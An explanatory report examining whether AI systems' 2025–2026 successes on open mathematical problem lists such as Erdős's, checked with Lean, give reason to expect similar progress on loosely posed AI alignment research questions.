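# Whether AI success on mathematical problem lists transfers to alignment problems

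## The argument, the reply and what "transfer" can mean

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems solved many open problems in mathematics, including some from public lists such as the catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a single release in October 2026 in which OpenAI published hundreds of preprints on open problems across most broad areas of mathematics. AI alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even where they cannot check it, also has long lists of open questions. People disagree about whether the success in mathematics gives any reason to expect success in alignment, and much of the disagreement comes from how differently the two fields pose their questions.

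Problem 11 on the Erdős list is to determine whether every odd number greater than 1 is, in the wording of Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 11*, "the sum of a squarefree number and a power of 2". A squarefree number has no repeated prime factor, so 30 = 2 × 3 × 5 is squarefree and 18 = 2 × 3 × 3 is not. For example, 15 is such a sum because 15 = 7 + 8. A proof for all odd numbers greater than 1 would settle the question, and so would a single counterexample. The website Erdős Problems still marked it as open in early 2025, although computers had found no counterexample up to 2<sup>50</sup>, about 1.12 × 10<sup>15</sup>.

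By comparison, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), ends with a list of research ideas that includes "Mechanistic understanding of generalisation via whitebox methods". Generalisation here means how a model behaves on tasks unlike the ones it trained on, and whitebox methods look at the model's internal computations as well as its answers. Many researchers would like to have this understanding, but the item doesn't specify what would count as achieving it. One researcher might produce a theory and twenty experiments that support it, and another might accept all twenty results and still deny that they amount to understanding.

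### Lists, checkers and backlogs

In this report, a problem list is a public, curated catalogue of open mathematical problems, each with its own entry and status. The mathematician Thomas Bloom started the Erdős list in 2023, and it now holds 1,217 problems. An entry gives the problem's statement and history, and shows whether a computer-readable version exists, who is working on the problem and which visitors think it looks difficult or tractable, as on the page for Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1103*. A person or AI system new to the list can quickly see which problems are open and what an answer would look like.

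A proposed answer then needs a checker, which may be a program, a measurement or a human judge, to determine whether it is right. The strictest checker in mathematics is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that mechanically checks each step of a formal proof. Somebody first rewrites the problem in Lean, which is called formalisation. Problem 11, for example, becomes a one-line statement that every odd n greater than 1 can be written as k + 2<sup>l</sup> for some numbers k and l, with k squarefree. The solver then writes a proof in the same language.

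In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test of AI systems on 68 of Bloom's problems, a program called Comparator then checks each submission. It confirms that the submission proves the identical statement, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the proof passes Lean's kernel, the small core of the software that verifies each inference. The solver's reputation and the elegance of the write-up do not affect the result. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician meant. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) makes confidence in a checked solution conditional on somebody having formalised the statement correctly.

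An alignment backlog is a published collection of open alignment questions or research directions. There are many, and they look quite different from Bloom's site. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is by its own description largely "a list of lists", with 800 links, and its compilers spent about two hours on each entry. The LessWrong forum's collection *Open problems* includes both a 2018 question by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano ("are minimal circuits daemon-free?") and a post about preserving human heritage. Each line of the collection gives a title, date, reader score and number of comments, but not whether anyone has answered the question.

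Even people close to the field can lose track of which alignment problems are open. In a discussion under the post *Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, one commenter recalled that around 2012 to 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, had tried to divide alignment into problems for mathematicians. The commenter was no longer sure "what problems are still open and seem to matter".

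### The argument against transfer

A question is well-posed when its statement is so exact that competent readers agree on what would count as an answer. With that term the sceptical argument is short:

1. AI systems succeeded with the problem lists because each item is well-posed and has an answer that a checker can confirm.
2. Most items in alignment backlogs are not well-posed, and their answers have no reliable checker.
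3. Success that depends on these two features gives little reason to expect success where they are missing.
4. So the success with the problem lists gives little reason to expect AI systems to work through the alignment backlogs.

The University of Michigan's computational science institute, MICDE, holds a view close to the opening premise. It is planning *The Scientific Challenge Atlas*, a registry of scientific problems that AI might solve without new experiments. The organisers credit the advances in mathematics partly to a form that supplies "the question, the answer shape, and the verification criterion", and they exclude any problem that has no plausible path to verification. The atlas covers the sciences in general, not alignment, but "mechanistic understanding of generalisation" would probably not be accepted.

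That premise is a claim about causes, and there are other possible causes. *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) emphasizes the subject matter. The problems come mostly from number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have proved more accessible to language models than the rest of mathematics. They also vary widely in difficulty, which suits models whose abilities vary just as widely. If this is right, an exact statement and a checker may have been necessary but were not enough. That should worry optimists more than sceptics, because an alignment question could be rewritten exactly and still fall in an area where the models are weak.

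Alignment researchers have themselves noticed the gap described in the premise about backlogs. In January 2023 a LessWrong user asked, under the title *In your preferred area of AI alignment*, for the simplest concrete unsolved problem. "Concrete" meant that "a neutral third party would be able to consistently determine whether it's solved", and this definition is a good working test of both features at once. One answer pointed to Neel Nanda's series of 200 concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Some alignment questions therefore have the right form, so the premise has to be about how many do and whether those are the ones that matter.

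### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The usual terms for this, "crisp" and "fuzzy" tasks, come from a November 2024 essay by Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Bowkis and colleagues, who adopt the distinction, give the examples of proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. A task is fuzzy if reasonable experts may disagree about whether it was done successfully, as with deciding what a research paper implies. Crisp and fuzzy are the ends of a spectrum.

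Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise, by which they mean that human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. More training on human approval does not help with these tasks, because approval does not reliably indicate that a result is correct. Other fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses easily, and a developer can train a model on their judgements.

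A task can be hard to verify for several reasons. The LessWrong post *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* compares the usual division into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader of the post wanted above all to separate out the tasks that are hard to verify only because checking them takes a lot of resources, and expected AI to take those over much sooner than the others. An eighty-page proof in ordinary prose would be an example, because the theorem is exact but a specialist needs some weeks to check the proof.

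*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a difficulty specific to alignment. Researchers can find out whether a training method made a model faster by running the model, but they cannot safely find out whether a powerful model would do serious harm by giving it the chance. They therefore rely on proxies, which are measurable quantities used in place of properties that they cannot measure directly, such as a score on an honesty test. Computing the score is crisp, but researchers want to know what it implies about the model's conduct elsewhere, and judging that is fuzzy.

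In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some domains they check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment is informative, a hypothesis fits the data or the mathematics is right. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can't rely on experiments or formal methods and must rely on "just thinking about it". He counts a lot of alignment research as normal science and only part of it as conceptual research. If he is right, the sceptic goes too far in saying that most alignment problems lack checkable answers. Most may well lack exact statements, but normal science makes progress on many questions that nobody has stated exactly.

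I would add one complication to any such count, and Bowkis and colleagues supply the example.

A single item in a backlog can include both crisp and fuzzy work. In automated red-teaming, one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving. The coding can be crisp, but its usefulness depends on fuzzy choices about which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what happens in it.

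### The reply

The optimists' answer accepts most of this as a description of the backlogs today and denies that it has to stay that way:

1. Being well-posed is partly the product of work on the statement.
2. Much alignment work could receive that work, and come out as a theorem to prove or a score to raise.
3. Once a question has that form, AI systems can attack it as they attacked the problem lists.
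4. So the state of the backlogs mostly reflects work that nobody has done yet, and success could follow wherever somebody does it.

The history of the Erdős list supports the opening premise. Erdős sometimes stated his problems ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. One official goal of Google DeepMind's library of formalised conjectures, as reproduced in *Scaling the mathematics open problem benchmark*, is likewise to "clarify the precise meaning of conjectures through formalisation". Even Problem 11 needed a small correction. In early 2025 the website stated it for "every odd n", which is false for n = 1. Subtracting the smallest power of 2, which is 1, leaves 0, and 0 is not squarefree. The Lean version adds the condition that n is greater than 1.

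The best support for the premise about alignment work comes from Leike himself. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike calls automated alignment research "a hard fuzzy task" but denies that this blocks it. He argues that several areas already have measures of progress, such as automated audits of finished models and automated red-teaming of the safeguards around them. For other areas, he suggests that researchers could write a scoring guide, let AI systems optimise against it, and refine it until it became hard to cheat.

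Alignment questions need a different repair from Problem 11, though, because every concept in Problem 11 already had a definition. Christiano's question about minimal circuits is only partly defined. Computer scientists can define the smallest circuit that performs a task, but "daemon", roughly a part of the system that pursues aims of its own, has no agreed definition. Whoever supplies one also decides whether the answer will bear on the original worry. A tidy format also doesn't provide a way to check answers. *Prize for alignment research tasks* asked for tasks with a stated context and type of input, but its standard of success was output "roughly as good as" the examples, which someone has to judge. The reply is persuasive that questions can be rewritten, but only evidence can show how often a rewritten question keeps what made it worth asking.

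### Three claims inside "transfer"

Both sides speak of success carrying over, and the phrase covers three claims that could be true or false separately.

One kind of transfer is in ability, where becoming good at checkable problems also makes models better at research that people have to judge. If this holds, nobody needs to rewrite the backlogs first, because a sufficiently able model could turn a vague question into a good one. Bowkis and colleagues caution against treating models' skill at writing, a fuzzy task, as evidence of this transfer. People can judge writing, so direct training on human feedback explains the skill without any spillover from mathematics.

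Another claim is that the working method transfers. The method is to list exact items, make many attempts at each, and use a checker to throw out the failures. It could transfer even if ability did not. A model with poor research judgement can still be useful if it makes a thousand attempts and the checker reliably finds the one that works. The sceptical argument is really against this claim, and a successful reply would establish only this claim.

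The remaining claim is that solving the listed problems would together produce aligned systems. Mathematics hardly faces this question, because a proof of Problem 11 is valuable whether or not Problem 12 is solved. Alignment results are a means to an overall safety assessment, which is a judgement, based on all the evidence, of how likely an AI system is to be misaligned. Ten otherwise sound papers that share one mistaken assumption could make that judgement worse. Solving every problem on a list might therefore leave developers no better able to decide whether to release a model.

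These differences matter most for plans to hand alignment research over to AI agents. Leike's stated goal is to build "a model that's as good as us at alignment research" and that human researchers trust more than themselves to do this research well, rather than to align a superintelligence directly. Carlsmith's reason for hurry is that humans may run out of time if AI speeds up the development of more capable systems while safety work still depends on slow and scarce human labour. Where the method carries over, developers can use results from agents whose judgement they do not trust, because the checker verifies the results. Elsewhere they must rely on the agents' judgement, or on their own judgement of the agents' work. Carlsmith hopes to begin with the research that experiments and formal methods can evaluate, and to use large amounts of it to find better ways of evaluating the rest. Bowkis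 and colleagues are less sure that this will work for all of the research, because breaking a hard judgement into smaller ones may leave some on which experts still disagree.

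## What AI systems did with the mathematical lists

In practice, the method has more steps than listing, attempting and checking, and people still do several of them. Google DeepMind's work on the Erdős list in December 2025 shows the steps most clearly, because the team published how many answers it dropped at each one.

### A pass over 700 problems

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, started from all 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked as open. Over about a week they gave each statement to Aletheia, a mathematics research agent built on DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think model. Roughly speaking, "open" meant only that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and not found one.

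The team was too small to read 700 proposed proofs, so it filtered them with Aletheia's AI verifier, which checks arguments written in ordinary prose. The verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them working outside their own specialities, quickly narrowed these to 27, which specialists then examined closely. In the final count, 12 of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade. Of the other 200, 63 were correct and 137, more than two thirds, had fundamental flaws.

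But only 13 of the 63 correct proofs addressed the problem Erdős intended. Some of the other 50 missed it because the listed statement contained an error. More often, Aletheia chose a legitimate but unintended meaning of a technical term, because nobody had given it the definitions that Bloom's site uses. Many of the questions became trivial when read this way.

The team then had to find out whether those answers were new, which took longer than checking the mathematics. For five of the 13, Aletheia had found a published solution. For three more, it had worked out a proof, but the team later found an earlier one. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered Problem 1089, for example, though the paper's authors seem not to have noticed that they had settled an Erdős problem. The remaining five answers appeared to be new, though the team had at one stage counted nine. Two of the five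 answered whole problems, and the other three each answered one part of a problem with several parts.

Finally, experts judged how significant the new results were. They thought none of the five deserved a research paper on its own, and compared some to exercises for graduate students. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty".

### Formal proofs instead of prose

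In another DeepMind project, an agent wrote its proofs in Lean so that a program could filter and check them. According to Epoch AI, the agent attempted all 353 statements of Erdős problems that contributors had by then formalised in DeepMind's public library, and resolved nine. According to the link site backlist, the cost was a few hundred dollars per problem.

The nine statements came from seven problems, because the library lists parts and variants separately. The agent unambiguously settled four of the seven. The proofs passed Lean's check, but a person still had to decide which question Erdős had asked. On Problem 741, the agent disproved the claim under one reading of the word "density" and proved it under another, and a third reading is still open.

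Both DeepMind projects took the problems on their list regardless of difficulty. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose hard ones. In August 2026 he went through the 652 problems then open and picked those whose solution, if a human had found it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. This gave 68 formal conjectures from 65 problems. Epoch AI gave each of five models one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours and no human help. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, at costs of $218 and $247. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none.

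Astra also settled Problem 1 during that run, but the solution cost $405, which was over the limit, so it did not count. Erdős posed this problem in 1931, when he was 18, and called it perhaps his first serious one. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The powers of two 1, 2, 4, 8 have this property, but so does the set 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that, however large the set, its largest number could be smaller than that of the same-sized set of powers of two by at most some fixed factor. Astra proved that no such factor exists.

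Epoch AI then made many more attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures at least once. It resolved two of these on every attempt (six of six and four of four), and two others only once in three attempts. It completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures and resolved none of them. The whole effort cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, which resolved fewer conjectures.

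Epoch AI counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them by OpenAI's release earlier that month.

### Famous problems

In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved one of the best-known problems on the Erdős list. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points on a plane that can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points evenly spaced along a line give n − 1 such pairs, a square grid gives about 2n, and Erdős found in 1946 that a rescaled grid gives slightly more. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and specifically that the number of pairs grows no faster than n raised to a power that approaches 1 as n increases. OpenAI (2026) announced that the model had disproved this with a construction that gives at least n<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed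 that δ can be 0.014.

The model was a general-purpose system, not one specialised for mathematics. Outside mathematicians checked its proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. OpenAI had been testing the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" when it produced the proof. The announcement does not give the size of the collection or the results on the other problems.

In August OpenAI published ten more results, each with a Lean proof, on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The problems ranged from sphere packing to quantum complexity and included three of the listed Erdős problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the token cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 in total, although the programmer Simon Willison (2026) took the figure to be a limit for each problem. Willison also noted that OpenAI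 had not disclosed how many problems it had spent money on without solving them. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success, but he did not say how many.

### The October release and the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, this time with statistics about its attempts. Leech and colleagues report that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 (about 234) as fully solved and had proved special cases of another 27%. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so the release is more like one attempt at each of thousands of problems than thousands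 of repeated attempts per problem.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs between $100 and $1,000. The average excludes the thousands of failures, so the full cost per solution is higher.

Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the share as about a third. The figures may come from different dates, because OpenAI promised to keep adding formal proofs after the release. The remaining results depend on ordinary review, and OpenAI warned that some of them "could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal in frontier mathematics,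 and three withdrawals among 372 problems is few, but four days is very little time to read 722 papers.

One of the October papers concerned the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, all the zeros that matter have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously been able to rule out zeros in a strip of fixed width.

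Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to a related family of functions, which he had found with the company's Claude model. The proof came as 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that by the next day his machines at the University of Waterloo had compiled every file, replayed all of them through Lean's kernel and run a second, independently written kernel, with no errors. On 25 November a group at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

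Understanding the proof is slower work. Rubinstein and several AI systems are writing a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, and the draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen statements, none of which it yet proves outright in prose. The theorem is certain, but the readable account of its proof isn't finished, and the same is true of the October papers on a larger scale. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) is confident that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in those papers if and when they understood them.

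### What share of attempts succeeded

The hit rate is the share of attempted problems that end in a correct solution. For some of the best-known successes, nobody outside the company involved can calculate it.

| Campaign | Attempted | Solved | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, proofs in prose, December 2025 | 700 problems | 13, of which 5 apparently new | 1.9% (new: 0.7%) |
| DeepMind, Lean proof search | 353 statements | 9 | 2.5% |
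| OpenAI, unit distances, May 2026 | not published | 1 announced | unknown |
| OpenAI, ten results, August 2026 | not published | 10 | unknown |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra within $300 | 68 conjectures | 2 | 2.9% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 problems | 372, of which about 234 in full | 9% (in full: 6%) |

These rates do not form a trend, because the problems and budgets differed. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures for their difficulty, while DeepMind's 700 problems included any that nobody had got round to, so Astra's 2.9% is a much greater achievement than Aletheia's 1.9%. Even one company's figures can vary with the choice of problems and the counting rules, and Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%.

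The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture, which Epoch AI cites, that "successes are announced and failures are not." GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how misleading the successes can be without the failures. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI used the model in July 2026 to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for half a century. The same model scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős.

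### Were the problems easy or neglected?

AI systems may have succeeded mainly by solving problems that people had neglected, which would mean that exact statements and reliable checking deserve less of the credit. This explanation is largely right for the early results. Feng and colleagues thought that the right expert could easily have answered any of the questions Aletheia answered. They also suspected that people had found the apparently new solutions years before and had not thought them worth publishing. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had identified ten "open" Erdős problems whose solutions were already in the literature. Bloom, writing with Epoch AI, says that many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques.

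He makes exceptions for the unit-distance problem and for Problems 146 and 183, which OpenAI solved in August. These were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon told OpenAI that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the unit-distance problem.

By the end of 2026, there were too many exceptions for neglect to be the main explanation. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which had not been neglected and was perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics.

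The October release also suggests that the model did not succeed mainly on neglected problems, because its success rate was higher on prominent ones. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the release's results among the 500 leading open problems on a list that AI systems ranked. If OpenAI posed all 500 to its model, the success rate on them was 18%, about twice the rate for the release as a whole. If it posed fewer, the rate was higher. This does not show that prominent problems were easier, since they may have had more computing time, as the zeta function result apparently did.

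Only 78 of the 372 results in the October release, or 21%, are counterexamples. This gives little support to the related suspicion that AI systems are good mainly at finding counterexamples, which can be hard to find but easy to check.

A problem can receive a great deal of attention without receiving it from people who know the tools needed to solve it. The unit-distance proof uses tools well known to specialists in algebraic number theory, who were surprised that these applied to distances in the plane. Roman Sauer describes something similar in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). He had long used a trick from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long times, to solve problems about geometric shapes. OpenAI's model used the trick, together with two papers that built on it, to solve two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". Such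 problems were not neglected, but they may have been easier for a solver that knew several fields than for a specialist in one. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative", so he evidently did not think the connection made them easy.

A better test would compare AI's success rate on problems that few people had seriously tried with its rate on problems that many had. Contributors to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems provide the kind of data this test needs. They estimate how many mathematicians have made serious attempts on each problem, with estimates ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. Nobody could run the test on OpenAI's May and August results from the public record, because it requires the failures as well as the successes.

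### Had the models simply become strong enough?

The Erdős problems had been on Bloom's site since 2023, and Lean is older, so their existence alone cannot explain why so little happened before the end of 2025 and so much in the second half of 2026. The obvious difference is that the models improved.

FrontierMath Erdős gives the cleanest evidence that exact statements and a perfect checker are not sufficient. All five models had the same formal statements, checker and budget, but only the newest solved any problems. Epoch AI acknowledges a weakness in this comparison. Each model had to write its whole argument in Lean, including any standard results missing from Lean's mathematical library, so a weaker model might have found a correct idea but failed to formalise it. Some of the gap between the models could therefore be in formalisation rather than mathematics.

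Formalisation improved quickly over the same months. In May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, researchers at Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but the result was full of errors. In early September Anthropic announced that its agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Checking therefore improved along with the models. Stronger models made it possible to check far more mathematics, and checking allowed people to trust what the models produced. The dates alone are not enough to tell how much of the success came from the models' ability and how much from checking.

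Strong models can also find proofs without Lean, although mechanical checking greatly increased the number of answers people could examine. People checked the unit-distance proof, and more than half of the October results had no formal proof when Leech and colleagues counted them. First Proof, a test built from researchers' own unpublished theorems, relies entirely on human judgement. OpenAI ran a model on its ten problems in February 2026, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". In a second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and seven of the problems received at least one passing answer. Thirty expert referees graded the 39 submissions, with two or three assigned to each, and Epoch AI notes that people would have to repeat that work for every new system.

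The ability explanation is correct but incomplete. Unlike the neglect explanation, it doesn't compete with the explanation from exact statements, because a model may need both ability and an exact statement to solve a problem. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give the same model exact and vague versions of comparable questions and measure how much worse it did on the vague ones. None of these campaigns did that, since they all used problems that mathematicians had already tried to state precisely.

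DeepMind's pass through 700 problems comes closest to alignment problems, though by accident, because some of its problem statements were defective and others were open to misreading. The model was held back by these statements, not by its ability to produce a valid proof. Fifty of its proofs were correct but addressed a faulty or misread statement, while 13 answered the question Erdős meant.

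## How problems get exact statements, in mathematics and in alignment backlogs

The fifty correct proofs that did not answer Erdős's question all started from a list that a professional mathematician had been cleaning up for almost three years. Without that work there would probably have been more such proofs. Erdős scattered his problems over more than 1,000 papers and many letters, and he wrote for colleagues who could guess what he meant. Bloom, the visitors to his website and the people who translate problems into Lean turned his remarks into statements that a stranger or a machine can take literally. Alignment backlogs would need similar work, and some entries would need more.

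### Choosing the sensible reading

Bloom built the site for his own use. Quanta Magazine reports that he found it hard to keep track of which Erdős problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. He began with a couple of hundred and had nearly 1,000 by August 2025. He has chosen a reading where Erdős was ambiguous and reworded some problems to make them easier to follow. He asks visitors to tell him if he has accidentally changed the content.

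Choosing the right reading takes expertise because the wrong one is usually good mathematics too. Part of Problem 978 was whether infinitely many values f(n) of a polynomial of degree k are free of (k − 2)th powers, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides them. For some polynomials the answer is trivially no, because one such power divides every value. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on the library of Lean statements that Google DeepMind maintains, describes how several attempts to formalise the problem exposed gaps like this. The question now requires that k is greater than 3, that k is not a power of two, and that no prime's (k − 2)th power divides every value. An expert would have assumed conditions like these without writing them down.

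### Problem 728

Problem 728 was first stated in a trivial form, then repaired, then solved, and the public record of each step is unusually good. Write n! for the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The problem is how large the gap a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers and a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! exactly. In the version that Bloom's site displayed, the task was to find such numbers with a and b both larger than εn, where ε is a fixed positive number, and with a gap larger than C log n, for any constant C.

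For small ε there is a two-line answer. Let a and b both equal n. Then a! × b! and n! × (a + b − n)! both equal n! × n!, so the division is exact, and the gap is n, which is far larger than C log n once n is large.

Erdős can hardly have meant that. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer and one of the most active people on the site's forum, gives the background in a write-up of the solution, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). Erdős had already shown that if a! × b! divides n! alone, the gap can't exceed some constant multiple of log n. Presumably he wanted to know what happens around that size when n! is multiplied by the extra factor (a + b − n)!. The formal version in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* therefore adds an upper limit, so that the gap has to lie between C log n and C′ log n for any chosen C′ larger than C. This rules out a = b = n for large n, because the gap is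 then n, which outgrows every multiple of log n. Sothanaphan mentions that the easy answers can also be excluded by requiring a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n.

On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced a Lean proof of one version of an Erdős problem. He had obtained an informal argument from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and passed it to Aristotle, a Lean-based system from the startup Harmonic. The wording on the problem site was still vague, so nobody could be sure that this was the version Erdős intended. People on the forum discussed it, agreed on what the problem should be, and classed Barreto's result as partial. The next day he asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the agreed version. It could, and Aristotle produced the new formal proof on 6 January.

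The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, which makes the gap k. The divisibility condition then requires that the number of ways to choose k items from m + k divides the number of ways to choose m items from 2m. A nineteenth-century theorem of Kummer's shows that the exponent of a prime p in the second number's factorization equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. For example, adding 3 to itself in binary takes two carries, and there are 20 ways to choose 3 items from 6, which is 2<sup>2</sup> × 5. A counting argument then shows that, for every large M, some m between M and 2M produces enough carries for all the relevant primes at once. The resulting triples satisfy both repairs.

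Terence Tao soon observed that the method works for much larger gaps, up to about e<sup>c√(log n)</sup> for a small constant c, so the argument proves more than even the repaired problem required. Within a week AI systems had also solved Problems 729 and 401, and people then noticed that variations on the same argument solve both.

Lean accepted Barreto's first proof as well as his second. Between the two, people who knew the subject spent about a day in discussion. They reached agreement by putting an upper limit on a quantity already in the problem, which required no new concept.

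### When the formal version is wrong

Translating a problem into Lean can also change the question, and Lean cannot detect the change. A formal statement that fails to express the intended meaning of its source is called a misformalisation. DeepMind's library holds 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures and the rest are solved problems and supporting facts. By late 2026 its maintainers had corrected 291 misformalisations, which *Formal Conjectures* sorts by cause.

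| Cause of the error | Corrected |
|---|---|
| Formaliser misread Lean's syntax, such as where brackets belong | 9 |
| Formaliser overlooked how Lean represents an object | 103 |
| Formaliser dropped or distorted a condition in the source | 140 |
| Source relied on a convention that it did not mention | 23 |
| Wording changed as authors repeated the problem | 15 |
| Source itself did not express the intended problem | 1 (Problem 728) |

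An example from the second row is a definition of polynomials with only odd coefficients. In Lean every polynomial has a coefficient for every power of the variable, and those above its degree are zero. Zero is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition. Another formal statement was wrong because it missed an unstated convention in a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list. The problem concerns two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N<sup>0.49</sup> members, and whether some member of the first set and some member of the second must add up to a composite number. Green meant this for large N, but the first formal version covered every N. That version is false for N = 1, where both sets contain only 1 and the only sum is 2, a prime.

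In 252 of the 291 cases (87%), the informal statement was accurate and explicit, and the formaliser made the mistake. That is encouraging for automating formalisation, and contributors already use AI tools for most new submissions. But the count includes only errors that somebody caught, and a Lean expert is more likely to notice a misplaced bracket than a missed convention that specialists never write down.

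To catch errors, the maintainers have people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review each submission. They also encourage contributors who introduce a new definition to prove some easy facts about it, since a surprising failure suggests that the definition is wrong. DeepMind runs its prover AlphaProof across the library to try to prove and disprove the statements, and people who inspect the results mainly find misformalisations. An unexpectedly easy solution is thus often a sign of a bad statement, and the maintainers manually inspect any result on an open conjecture before they accept it. They also send corrections to the original sources, and Bloom regularly adjusts the wording on his site in response.

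Some errors still get through. The maintainers audited a random sample of 100 statements from the solved problems and supporting facts, and found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven were slightly different problems that were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. A solver could have received undeserved credit only on those three. The error rate could differ for open conjectures, which have no known proofs to compare the statements with.

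When a problem asks for a value, such as the smallest n with some property, a solver could answer "the smallest n with that property" and prove this correct. Lean can check the proof but not whether the answer is informative, so the library's maintainers leave that judgement to mathematicians, or to AI systems that can reason about the mathematics.

All of these checks need somebody who can recognise the intended meaning. For Problem 728, a handful of forum members did this and agreed. Alignment researchers could use the same procedure, with reviewers, easy test cases and automatic attempts to break a definition. They would have more trouble recognising the intended meaning, because reviewers may disagree about what was meant by a word like "deceptive".

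### What else an entry records

Bloom's list gives each problem a permanent number as well as a statement, so when the wording of Problem 728 changed while people were working on it, Barreto, forum users and DeepMind could still tell that they were discussing the same problem.

Each problem also has a status, which can be wrong. Bloom warns on the pages for open problems that the status "reflects the current belief of the owner". On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a language model's solution to Problem 333, believing it was the first Erdős problem solved by a language model. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper. Statuses in DeepMind's library can be wrong too. Of 100 conjectures listed as open that its maintainers picked at random, 17 have since moved to "solved", and the solutions to three of those were already in the literature.

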